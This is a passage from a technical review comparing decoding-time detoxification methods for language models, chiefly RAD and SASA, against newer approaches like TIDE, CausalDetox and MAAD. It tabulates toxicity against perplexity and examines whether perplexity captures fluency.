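| Unsteered | 0.883 / 6.88 | 0.883 / 6.88 | 0.870 / 5.28 | 0.870 / 5.28 |
| 10 | 0.822 / 7.69 | 0.805 / 7.17 | 0.843 / 5.33 | 0.829 / 5.72 |
| 50 | 0.681 / 7.32 | 0.545 / 11.47 | 0.757 / 5.59 | 0.624 / 6.75 |
| 100 | 0.596 / 7.55 | 0.433 / 13.64 | 0.684 / 5.92 | 0.528 / 7.03 |
| 300 | 0.438 / 9.32 | 0.297 / 15.19 | 0.550 / 6.86 | 0.442 / 7.17 |
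| 500 | 0.383 / 10.26 | 0.267 / 15.40 | 0.481 / 7.33 | 0.426 / 7.20 |

With Llama-2-7B, the two curves cross. The next table compares SASA's measured toxicity with RAD's interpolated toxicity at the same perplexity.

| Perplexity | RAD, interpolated | SASA, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5.72 | 0.728 | 0.829 |
| 6.75 | 0.566 | 0.624 |
| 7.03 | 0.525 | 0.528 |
| 7.17 | 0.504 | 0.442 |
| 7.20 | 0.500 | 0.426 |

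RAD is less toxic up to a perplexity of about 7.0, and SASA is less toxic above it. The introduction to the SASA paper compares SASA's toxicity of 0.426 with RAD's 0.481 and describes SASA's output as 10 per cent less toxic at similar perplexity. Both figures are for β = 500, where the perplexities are close, at 7.20 and 7.33. At exactly 7.20, SASA's toxicity is about 15 per cent lower than RAD's, so the published comparison slightly understates SASA's lead there. At a perplexity of 6.75, RAD's toxicity is about 9 per cent lower than SASA's.

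At a perplexity of 7.20, SASA's toxic rate is 44.7 per cent and RAD's is about 52 per cent. That gap is too large to be due to chance in the selection of prompts, because with 1,225 prompts the standard error of a toxic rate near 50 per cent is about 1.4 percentage points. At a perplexity of 7.03, the difference between the two methods is too small to matter.

The curves cross because they bend in opposite directions. When β rises from 10 to 50, each 0.1 cut in SASA's toxicity adds about 0.50 points of perplexity. When β rises from 100 to 500, the same cut adds only 0.17 points. For RAD, the perplexity added by each 0.1 cut grows instead, from 0.30 points to 0.69. Most of SASA's perplexity increase therefore comes early, and toxicity then falls much further with little added perplexity, until SASA's choices are nearly fixed and the results level off.

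A likely reason is the loss of variety at high β, which lowers entropy and so offsets most of the added KL divergence.

With GPT-2 Large, RAD is less toxic than SASA at every perplexity that both methods cover. At a perplexity of 10.26, RAD's toxicity is 0.383 and SASA's is about 0.618. SASA matches RAD's 0.383 only at a perplexity of about 14.2. SASA again reaches a lower minimum toxicity than RAD, 0.267, but at a perplexity of 15.40, more than double that of the unsteered model.

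The only exception to RAD's advantage with GPT-2 Large is at β = 10, where RAD has higher toxicity and higher perplexity than SASA. This makes little practical difference, because RAD does better on both measures at β = 50. SASA's perplexity of 7.17 at β = 10 is still lower than any RAD reached on these prompts, so a user with a very strict perplexity limit might prefer SASA at that setting, although it reduces toxicity only from 0.883 to 0.805.

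SASA's lead on the challenging prompts thus depends on the base model. Llama-2-7B's embeddings may be more informative than GPT-2 Large's, or the tokenizer mismatch may have hurt RAD's performance. Troshin and colleagues built a version of RAD for Llama 2 that avoids the mismatch, but the SASA paper doesn't test it. Using that version could move or remove the crossing point.

### Threats, insults and profanity

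Perspective also scores specific kinds of toxicity, and Ko and colleagues report results for five of them for Llama-2-7B on the challenging prompts. They call each figure the probability of the attribute, and presumably calculated it the same way as the toxic rate. The table compares RAD and SASA at two perplexities, one below the crossing point and one above it. The figures for RAD are interpolated.

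| | Unsteered | RAD at 6.75 | SASA at 6.75 | RAD at 7.20 | SASA at 7.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 0.292 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Identity attack | 0.249 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Insult | 0.760 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.181 |
| Profanity | 0.929 | 0.507 | 0.593 | 0.418 | 0.380 |
| Threat | 0.308 | 0.142 | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.024 |

At a perplexity of 6.75, RAD has the lower overall toxicity, but SASA produces far fewer threats and somewhat fewer attacks on people's identity. RAD does better on insults and profanity, which are much more common and so dominate the overall score. At a perplexity of 7.20, SASA scores lower on all five measures, by a factor of more than four for threats but by only 9 per cent for profanity.

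Threats can be harder to recognise than swear words because they may consist entirely of ordinary words. A small reward model may therefore do well on profanity but miss more threats than a classifier built on the embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, someone more worried about threats than swearing has a reason to prefer SASA, even at perplexities where its overall toxicity is higher.

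Profanity also accounts for most of the toxicity that remains after steering. Ko and colleagues list four of SASA's failures, and in each the continuation contains a single swear word or a quoted obscenity. In one, the prompt is a common vulgar idiom missing its last word, and SASA completes it. In another, a man uses a rude word for himself while apologising, and the researchers consider it debatable whether the sentence is toxic.

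The paper also compares four of RAD's continuations with SASA's. Ko and colleagues conclude that SASA removes offensive content more effectively, while RAD keeps some of the explicit language. In one case, RAD repeats almost the whole prompt, including its swear word. SASA generated its continuations at β = 50, where its perplexity on these prompts is 6.75, but the paper gives no β for RAD's. Four examples without matched perplexities are weak evidence compared with the averages.

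### An instruction-tuned model, AttaQ and BOLD

At equal perplexity, SASA's lead over RAD is clearest with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the challenging prompts, SASA at β = 100 has a toxicity of 0.283 and a perplexity of 7.39. RAD at β = 300 has nearly the same perplexity, 7.40, but a toxicity of 0.408. SASA's toxicity is 31 per cent lower, and the perplexities are close enough to compare without interpolation.

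The unsteered model has a toxicity of 0.727 and a toxic rate of 89.2 per cent, only slightly better than Llama-2-7B, even though Meta trained it to avoid harmful answers. SASA lowers these to 0.234 and 17.1 per cent at β = 500. Most of the drop in toxicity occurs by β = 100; Ko and colleagues report 0.283 at that setting and 0.243 at β = 300.

SASA also does better on AttaQ, the set of adversarial questions. With Llama-2-7B at β = 500, SASA has a toxicity of 0.142 and a perplexity of 6.3, compared with 0.264 and 10.5 for RAD. RAD's toxicity was even higher at every lower β, so no tested RAD setting matches SASA's toxicity at a perplexity of 6.3 or above. The SASA paper puts the difference in toxicity at 42 per cent, but its figures work out at 46 per cent.

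RAD's perplexity on AttaQ is surprisingly high. With the same β and base model, it was only 6.41 on the non-toxic prompts and 7.33 on the challenging ones. SASA's perplexity was lower on AttaQ (6.3) than on those two sets (7.59 and 7.20). Ko and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The table below gives average maximum toxicity and toxic rate for AttaQ and for the first 1,000 prompts of BOLD, again with Llama-2-7B. It doesn't include perplexity, so RAD and SASA can be compared here only at equal β.

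| β | RAD, AttaQ | SASA, AttaQ | RAD, BOLD | SASA, BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.468 / 37.9% | 0.468 / 37.9% | 0.214 / 3.0% | 0.214 / 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.401 / 27.1% | 0.374 / 23.2% | 0.092 / 0.5% | 0.073 / 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.342 / 16.8% | 0.196 / 4.4% | 0.067 / 0.2% | 0.035 / 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.296 / 11.5% | 0.151 / 1.9% | 0.055 / 0.0% | 0.026 / 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.264 / 8.5% | 0.142 / 1.8% | 0.050 / 0.0% | 0.023 / 0.0% |

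Without steering, only 30 of the 1,000 BOLD prompts lead to a toxic continuation, and steering at β = 10 reduces that number to five with RAD and three with SASA. Stronger steering mostly lowers toxicity scores that were already far below 0.5, which is hard to justify if perplexity rises as it does on other prompts.

Ko and colleagues also used BOLD to test for gender bias, with 776 prompts about American actresses and 776 about American actors. Unsteered Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 6.6 per cent of the prompts about actresses and 3.1 per cent of those about actors. At β = 500, SASA reduced both rates to zero, and RAD reduced them to 0.3 per cent for actresses and zero for actors.

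SASA reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.243 to 0.027 for actresses and from 0.213 to 0.023 for actors. The absolute gap shrank, but the score for actresses went from 14 per cent higher than the score for actors to 17 per cent higher. With RAD, the scores were 0.048 for actresses and 0.050 for actors.

### Other methods without a reward model

RAD uses a second model, so Ko and colleagues also compare SASA with two methods that, like SASA, don't. Self-Debiasing (2021) adds a description of the unwanted behaviour to the prompt, finds which words the model then makes likely, and lowers their probability in the real continuation. Its parameter λ sets the strength. ToxificationReversal (2023) also uses a negative prefix, to find a direction to steer away from. The table shows the methods' results with GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts.

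| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.380 | 39.4% | 14.27 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 50 | 0.286 | 27.7% | 21.56 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 0.263 | 24.3% | 23.55 |
| ToxificationReversal | 0.773 | 88.3% | 45.78 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.267 | 23.6% | 15.40 |

ToxificationReversal does badly on both toxicity and perplexity. At a perplexity of 14.27, Self-Debiasing has a toxicity of 0.380, and interpolation puts SASA at about 0.378, which is practically the same. The paper concludes that SASA wins by a large margin because it compares Self-Debiasing's 0.380 with SASA's 0.267 at a perplexity of 15.40. It calls the two perplexities similar, at about 15, but SASA's toxicity falls steeply between them.

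SASA's advantage appears just above that point. At a perplexity of 15.40, Self-Debiasing would have a toxicity of about 0.365, and it gets slightly below SASA's 0.267 only at a perplexity of 23.55. RAD has almost the same toxicity as the weakest Self-Debiasing setting, 0.383, at a perplexity of just 10.26.

### Adding a list of banned words

Much of the remaining toxicity is profanity, so banning words is an obvious addition. Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. The table shows their results at every β, again with Llama-2-7B on the challenging prompts.

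| β | SASA alone | Toxic rate | SASA with banned words | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.829 / 5.72 | 94.2% | 0.517 / 14.15 | 49.5% |
| 50 | 0.624 / 6.75 | 68.6% | 0.318 / 18.02 | 17.8% |
| 100 | 0.528 / 7.03 | 56.9% | 0.247 / 18.84 | 12.1% |
| 300 | 0.442 / 7.17 | 46.8% | 0.190 / 19.51 | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.426 / 7.20 | 44.7% | 0.178 / 19.66 | 8.0% |

At β = 500, the combination has nearly four times the perplexity of the unsteered model, and the ban causes most of the rise. At β = 10, where SASA does little steering, the ban more than doubles perplexity, from 5.72 to 14.15.

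The ban with weak steering (β = 10) does worse than SASA alone at β = 500, which has lower toxicity (0.426 against 0.517) and about half the perplexity. The ban is useful only for someone who needs a toxicity below 0.426 and can accept a perplexity of more than 14. The paper doesn't combine RAD with the same list, so these results don't show that SASA is better than RAD.

Ko and colleagues consider word lists inadequate. A list won't catch a biased statement made entirely of neutral words. Many listed words also have ordinary uses, and banning them can prevent a model from discussing subjects that need them.

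### Choosing a method and β

To choose a setting, a user can measure the unsteered model's perplexity on representative prompts, decide how large an increase is acceptable, and pick the least toxic setting within that limit. For Llama-2-7B, the table shows the lowest toxicity that each method reaches with β up to 500 when perplexity may rise by at most 20 per cent or 40 per cent above the unsteered level. Values marked "≈" are interpolated.

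| Prompts | Perplexity ceiling | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 6.17 (+20%) | 0.161 at β ≈ 350 | 0.258 at β ≈ 20 |
| Challenging | 6.34 (+20%) | 0.625 at β ≈ 190 | 0.706 at β ≈ 35 |
| Non-toxic | 7.20 (+40%) | 0.143 at β = 500 | 0.164 at β ≈ 80 |
| Challenging | 7.39 (+40%) | 0.481 at β = 500 | 0.426 at β = 500 |

Under the 20 per cent ceiling, RAD is the better choice for both non-toxic and challenging prompts. Under the 40 per cent ceiling, SASA is better on challenging prompts, but RAD is still better on non-toxic ones, even though its perplexity at β = 500 is only 6.41, well below the ceiling. With GPT-2 Large, RAD is better for both kinds of prompt under both ceilings. The interpolated values of β are only starting points, so users should measure toxicity and perplexity again at the chosen setting.

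A user who can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart in advance has to choose one β for both. SASA at β = 500 would exceed the 40 per cent ceiling on non-toxic prompts, where its perplexity is 7.59. Lowering β to about 80 would bring it within the ceiling, but its toxicity on the challenging prompts would rise to about 0.57. RAD at β = 500 stays below the ceiling on both sets and is less toxic on both than SASA at β of about 80. If the user raised the ceiling to 50 per cent, SASA at β = 500 would meet it on both sets, and its toxicity would be lower than that of any RAD setting in the paper.

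## Do the results hold in later tests, and do newer methods do better?

In an independent 2026 test, RAD lowered toxicity on all four models, while SASA had little effect on most of them at a low temperature. Several newer methods reportedly achieve less toxicity at similar or lower perplexity. Of the four most recent, only TIDE comes from a paper that also tests RAD and SASA.

### RAD and SASA at a temperature of 0.1

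Saglam and Kalogerias tested both methods on GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, none of which had received safety training. They used 1,199 of the challenging prompts and, as in earlier tests, generated 20-token continuations. The main differences from those tests were a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 and three continuations per prompt instead of 25. Both changes lower the highest toxicity score per prompt, so unsteered GPT-2 Large has an average maximum toxicity of 0.591 here, compared with 0.883 in the SASA paper.

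Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

| | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 / 4.13 | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.572 / 3.54 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 / 5.50 | 0.206 / 4.31 | 0.174 / 5.18 | 0.240 / 4.47 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 / 6.25 | 0.167 / 5.01 | 0.146 / 5.33 | 0.194 / 5.19 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 / 7.21 | 0.149 / 5.99 | 0.129 / 7.06 | 0.167 / 6.07 |
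| RAD, β = 300 | 0.070 / 19.46 | 0.100 / 17.99 | 0.084 / 22.40 | 0.098 / 17.03 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 / 4.18 | 0.545 / 3.39 | 0.331 / 4.26 | 0.579 / 3.53 |
| SASA, β = 75 | 0.587 / 4.20 | 0.533 / 3.41 | 0.333 / 3.82 | 0.575 / 4.27 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 / 4.20 | 0.522 / 3.47 | 0.331 / 4.30 | 0.576 / 3.57 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.557 / 4.17 | 0.283 / 11.77 | 0.281 / 5.67 | 0.546 / 6.42 |

At β = 50, RAD cuts toxicity by between 49 per cent (Qwen) and 65 per cent (GPT-2 Large) and raises perplexity by 21 to 33 per cent. At higher β, the perplexity added by each further cut in toxicity rises as steeply as it did in 2023. With GPT-2 Large, each 0.01 cut adds about 0.2 points of perplexity between β = 50 and β = 100, 1.9 points between 100 and 300, and 20 points between 300 and 500.

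SASA barely changes the output up to β = 100. At β = 500, it raises the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B to 6.42, but toxicity is still 0.546. RAD has a toxicity of 0.167 at a slightly lower perplexity.

RAD also does better than SASA on AttaQ, where SASA was clearly ahead with Llama-2-7B in the SASA paper. With Llama 3.1-8B, RAD reaches a toxicity of 0.113 at a perplexity of 3.92, while SASA gets no lower than 0.169, at a perplexity of 5.17.

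On BOLD, stronger steering sometimes increased toxicity. RAD lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity from 0.059 to 0.031 at β = 100, but at β = 500 it was back up to 0.035 and perplexity had risen from 5.17 to 9.39. SASA at β = 500 raised Llama 3.1-8B's toxicity from 0.044 to 0.047 and more than doubled its perplexity. The increases in toxicity are tiny, but they are consistent with over-optimising an imperfect score when almost no toxicity is left to remove.

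### Why SASA had so little effect

Saglam and Kalogerias argue that at a temperature of 0.1, SASA's bonuses are too small to change which token is chosen. Dividing the logits by 0.1 makes every gap between them ten times larger, so one token gets nearly all the probability. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95.

The RAD code in IBM's toolkit, which Saglam and Kalogerias used for both methods, applies the temperature first, then truncates, then adds β times the reward. If SASA follows the same order, "the" becomes as likely as "all" only if its bonus is larger by 3, compared with 0.3 at a temperature of 1. SASA's shares can be very close together. If the shares for these two words differed by 0.01, the β needed would be 300, compared with 30 at a temperature of 1.

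RAD largely avoids this problem in IBM's toolkit because the code rescales the rewards at each step to run from 0 to 1. If "the" had the highest reward and "all" the lowest, a β of 3 would be enough. The rescaling may also explain why Saglam and Kalogerias found that this version of RAD worked better in their setting than Deng and Raffel's original code.

The temperature can explain the results up to β = 100. At a temperature of 0.1, SASA with β = 100 gives the shares the same weight relative to the logits as β = 10 does at a temperature of 1, and in the SASA paper β = 10 achieved little on the challenging prompts. By the same arithmetic, β = 500 should resemble β = 50 at a temperature of 1, which lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity from 0.883 to 0.545 in that paper. Here it fell only from 0.591 to 0.557, so something else must have been limiting SASA on this model. (Adding the shares before applying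 the temperature would make steering stronger, which would leave the result even harder to explain.)

SASA may often have had only one candidate token to choose from. IBM's demonstrations of RAD and SASA both use nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and at a temperature of 0.1 the nucleus can easily shrink to a single token. In the four-token example, "all" passes 0.9 by itself. When only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, the nucleus shrinks to one if that token was 25 per cent more likely than the other before the temperature was applied. Top-k sampling, by contrast, keeps k tokens at any temperature.

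Nucleus sampling that left only one token to choose from would fit SASA's results for GPT-2 Large but not those for Gemma 2-2B. With Gemma, SASA at β = 500 roughly halved toxicity and raised perplexity from 3.36 to 11.77, so it must often have had several candidate tokens, including unlikely ones. RAD must have had such candidates too, since its perplexity with GPT-2 Large reached 35.79 at β = 500. Saglam and Kalogerias don't report their truncation settings. If RAD and SASA had different candidate sets, part of the gap between them comes from truncation.

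### The same test at a temperature of 1

In an appendix, Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the test on two of the models, using a temperature of 1 and 25 continuations per prompt. The cells give average maximum toxicity, perplexity and toxic rate.

| | GPT-2 Large | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.912 / 7.66 / 99.1% | 0.589 / 7.59 / 63.7% |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.519 / 10.79 / 48.5% | 0.577 / 6.47 / 61.7% |
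| RAD, β = 75 | 0.401 / 11.30 / 33.7% | 0.521 / 6.65 / 54.9% |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.366 / 12.22 / 22.6% | 0.481 / 7.06 / 49.2% |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.501 / 11.53 / 57.6% | 0.566 / 6.58 / 60.0% |
| SASA, β = 75 | 0.451 / 12.89 / 47.2% | 0.566 / 6.62 / 59.6% |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.448 / 13.57 / 44.3% | 0.558 / 6.90 / 59.5% |

SASA again reduces toxicity with GPT-2 Large, and its results are close to those in the SASA paper, which reports a toxicity of 0.545 and a perplexity of 11.47 at β = 50. With this model, RAD is still less toxic than SASA at equal perplexity. At a perplexity of 11.53, SASA's toxicity is 0.501 and RAD's is about 0.39 by interpolation.

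RAD needs a much smaller β in IBM's version than in the SASA paper, probably because of the stretched rewards. RAD needed a β of 500 there to reach a toxicity of 0.383, at a perplexity 49 per cent above the unsteered model's. IBM's version reaches the same toxicity at a β of about 90, with perplexity up by 54 per cent.

The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to interpret. Both methods lower perplexity below the unsteered level, perhaps because steering made the choices more certain or because the unsteered text came from a larger candidate set. RAD at β = 100 cuts toxicity by only 18 per cent, compared with 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.1. Taking the maximum over 25 continuations instead of three makes the test harder, but may not explain such a large difference, which the paper doesn't discuss.

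Saglam and Kalogerias didn't run Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 1. SASA's best results in the original paper were with Llama models at higher perplexities, so this test neither confirms nor refutes those results. It does show that users can't rely on SASA at the low temperatures that Saglam and Kalogerias describe as standard for chat systems.

### TIDE

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the paper on IBM's toolkit, sorts steering methods by whether they change the prompt, the model's weights or architecture, its activations, or the decoding process. RAD and SASA change the decoding process. Saglam and Kalogerias propose TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings), which changes the prompt.

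TIDE works on input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model. (SASA's embeddings come from the other end of the model.) Each round has four steps:

1. The program adds small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, producing eight altered versions, or 16 for Llama.
2. The model completes the original and each altered version, and the Perspective API scores the completions.
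3. The program combines the random changes into one direction, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the direction that lowers toxicity.

In symbols, the direction that raises toxicity is

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] Uᵢ / μ

where X is the prompt's embeddings, Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting completion, Uᵢ is a random change and μ sets its size. Suppose the original completion scores 0.8, one change lowers the score to 0.3 and another raises it to 0.9. The program then moves five times as far along the first change as it moves away from the second. It needs no gradients from the model or from Perspective, only scores.

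The process stops when the completion scores below 0.5 or after ten rounds. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings keeps the prompt from changing too much. Converting the final embeddings back to text gave the original prompt every time, so the changes were too small to change any token.

In the low-temperature test, TIDE lowers GPT-2 Large's toxicity to 0.156 at a perplexity of 5.53, compared with 0.209 at 5.50 for RAD. However, TIDE minimises the same Perspective score that the test uses to measure toxicity, while RAD doesn't use Perspective scores during generation. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The table compares TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity.

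| | Perspective, TIDE | Perspective, RAD | Detoxify, TIDE | Detoxify, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (RAD β = 50) | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2-2B (β = 50) | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B (β = 10) | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (β = 75) | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

TIDE stays ahead on all four models, so its gains aren't limited to Perspective. But its lead over RAD with GPT-2 Large shrinks from 25 per cent to 6 per cent, and with Llama it is only 3 per cent. The lead grows only with Qwen.

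TIDE also gets many more attempts than RAD. With GPT-2 Large, it averages 3.17 rounds of nine completions, or about 29 scored completions per prompt. The paper doesn't include a natural comparison, in which RAD or the unsteered model would generate 29 continuations at a higher temperature and keep the one that Perspective rates least toxic.

At a temperature of 1, TIDE averages the scores of eight completions for each version of the prompt, or about 160 completions per prompt. It then reaches a toxicity of 0.324 with GPT-2 Large, and none of the 1,199 prompts leads to a toxic continuation. That is surprising, because an average below 0.5 wouldn't normally rule out a score above 0.5 among 25 new continuations. At this temperature, TIDE's perplexity of 13.98 is higher than RAD's at any tested β, so it isn't clear which method is better at equal perplexity.

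TIDE's extra attempts make it slower than RAD. It takes 2.9 to 9.0 seconds per prompt on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for RAD. The most toxic prompts raise TIDE's average because they need extra rounds, but half of the prompts take no more than about three seconds. The difference could be larger if both methods ran with the same setup, because TIDE used vLLM, software built for fast batch generation, while RAD ran in IBM's toolkit without caching.

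### Changing the activations

The low-temperature test also included DeStein (2024), which adds a direction to the model's internal activations, found by comparing activations on toxic and non-toxic text. With GPT-2 Large, DeStein has a toxicity of 0.116 at a perplexity of 8.72. A straight line between the RAD settings on either side gives RAD about 0.126 at that perplexity. But those settings are far apart, and a curve between them would put RAD's figure lower, so the methods are roughly equal on these prompts. On BOLD, DeStein reaches 0.020, lower than RAD at any β. Saglam and Kalogerias tested DeStein only on GPT-2 Large because its code is specific to the GPT-2 family.

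*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes activations more selectively. It looks for the attention heads (the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens) most responsible for toxic text. It scores each head by estimating how likely it is that toxicity appears when the head's signal is present and disappears when it is absent. During generation, it shifts the outputs of the highest-scoring heads towards their values on non-toxic text, and a parameter α sets the size of the shift.

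The models were instruction-tuned versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Detoxify measured toxicity, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites:

| Heads changed | α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.44 | 1.37 |
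| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.88 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |

The pattern resembles RAD's. The first cut in toxicity, of 23 per cent, raises perplexity by 3 per cent, and nearly eliminating toxicity more than doubles perplexity. At the strongest setting, the fluency rating falls to less than a third of its original value, so much of the text is probably incoherent.

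Wang and colleagues also asked two people to rate 60 continuations without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184 and fluency from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The drop in toxicity amounts to only about three of the 60 texts, which is weak evidence. The paper compares CausalDetox with the unsteered model and with inference-time intervention, an earlier method for changing attention heads, but doesn't test RAD or SASA.

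### Comparing layers, and rewriting the answer

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no second model. It uses the provisional next-token probabilities that every layer of a language model can give. It finds the layer whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe response, then combines that layer's probabilities with those of two other layers to estimate which tokens are harmful. It lowers the probability of those tokens in the final layer's output. DSCD also excludes tokens far less likely than the top one, which limits the damage to fluency.

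Dong and colleagues tested DSCD mainly on chat models with adversarial prompts. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average share of safe responses rose from 42 to 58 per cent, while a fluency score based on n-grams (higher is better) fell from 7.82 to 7.49. With Llama-2-7B-chat, safe responses rose from 58 to 66 per cent and fluency fell from 7.33 to 6.87. DINM, which edits the model's weights, raised safe responses on Llama-2-7B-chat to 95 per cent but lowered fluency to 5.85. The comparison leaves out RAD and SASA, and DSCD cannot be placed on the same trade-off curve as them without perplexity or Perspective scores.

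*From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes MAAD, which rewrites the base model's answer instead of steering it token by token. The rewriting model is Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1 billion parameters and is trained to copy acceptable answers and correct the others. Its training data pair each toxic prompt and its continuation with a version in which a chatbot has replaced the prompt's toxic words and the base model has continued from the edited prompt.

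The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.571 | 59.4% | 33.80 | 0.873 |
| ToxificationReversal | 0.351 | 31.0% | 47.46 | 0.822 |
| DExperts | 0.311 | 26.1% | 55.73 | 0.823 |
| DeStein | 0.284 | 11.8% | 49.89 | 0.874 |
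| MAAD | 0.223 | 5.9% | 25.32 | 0.864 |

MAAD has the lowest toxicity and a lower perplexity than the unsteered model. This is possible because the rewriting model can replace the whole sentence with a more conventional one, rather than picking from the base model's candidates at each step. Part of the drop in perplexity comes from a stricter truncation rule, which removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. With ordinary truncation, perplexity is 27.63. The scorer, Llama-2-7B, may also assign lower perplexity to the rewriting model's style because the two models belong to the same family.

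Shang and colleagues compare MAAD with ten methods, but not with RAD or SASA. The "Self-Detoxify" row in their table refers to ToxificationReversal, not SASA. Their results relate to RAD only indirectly, since MAAD beats DeStein in their tests and DeStein roughly matched RAD on the challenging prompts with GPT-2 Large. The models, temperatures and scorers differ too much for this to establish a ranking.

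MAAD has a practical advantage over RAD, SASA and TIDE, which all need more access to the base model. MAAD needs only the model's text, so it works with models that users can reach only through an online service. Shang and colleagues applied it to the GPT-3 model davinci-002 and lowered its average maximum toxicity from 0.453 to 0.172.

### Instruction-tuned models and longer texts

The only instruction-tuned model in these tests of RAD and SASA is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), which the SASA paper used. Saglam and Kalogerias chose models without safety training because they produce more toxic text. CausalDetox and DSCD were tested on instruction-tuned models, but those comparisons did not include RAD or SASA.

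Instruction tuning often makes a model concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which could weaken SASA as a low temperature does. SASA's good results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are evidence against this, but from only one model.

There is even less evidence on longer texts. Every measurement of RAD and SASA described here used continuations of about 20 tokens. IBM's demonstrations generate up to 100 tokens at a temperature of 0.6, but each shows a single prompt. The SASA prompt describes someone being thrown to the ground and ends with "and say:". The unsteered model continued it once with a mild threat and once with an accusation of rape. Because unsteered runs vary this much, one harmless continuation from SASA is weak evidence about the effect of steering.

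Results for 20-token continuations don't carry over directly to longer texts. If each stretch of 20 tokens had a 2 per cent chance of containing something toxic, independently of the others, a 100-token text would have a chance of about 10 per cent. The toxic rate, meaning the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, would rise from about 40 per cent to 92 per cent. The actual rate for longer texts could be higher or lower, since a toxic phrase makes further toxicity more likely and a harmless opening makes it less likely.

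## Does perplexity capture the quality of a continuation?

Perplexity captures only part of a continuation's quality. It rises when a text contains improbable words, which are often mistakes, but it can also be very low for repetitive text and high for good, original prose. Neither Deng and Raffel nor Ko and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the continuations, so perplexity is the main evidence about the side effects of RAD and SASA.

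### Perplexity and fluency ratings

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity predicts the fluency of steered text in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models (three sizes of Qwen3, and SmolLM3-3B). They ran each version without steering and with five methods for steering it toward a concept, such as carrots: a prompt, fine-tuning on sentences about the concept, and three ways of shifting the model's activations. For each of the 48 combinations of model version and condition, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 60 concepts.

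A larger model, OLMo2-32B-IT, rated the fluency of each continuation as 0, 1 or 2. To check its ratings, the researchers rated about 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The model's fluency ratings matched theirs in 85 per cent of cases and differed by two points in only 1 per cent. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.62. Kappa between the human raters, measured on a small shared set, averaged 0.82 across all the qualities they rated. The model's ratings are therefore usable, though probably less consistent than a person's.

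Across the 48 combinations, the rank correlation between average fluency and average perplexity was 0. The correlation was 0.81 for the type-token ratio, a much simpler measure that divides the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words.

Some of the paper's examples show how perplexity goes wrong. OLMo2-13B, another model, did the scoring.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
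| Two plain sentences about the carrot's root and its vitamins | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

After a phrase has occurred two or three times, the scoring model assigns it a high probability, so each further repetition adds almost no surprisal. The question about the carrot is grammatical, but its last word is unexpected, and the sentence is too short for the other words to offset it. Fine-tuned models in the study often wrote vivid, varied sentences, which raised perplexity without making the text less fluent.

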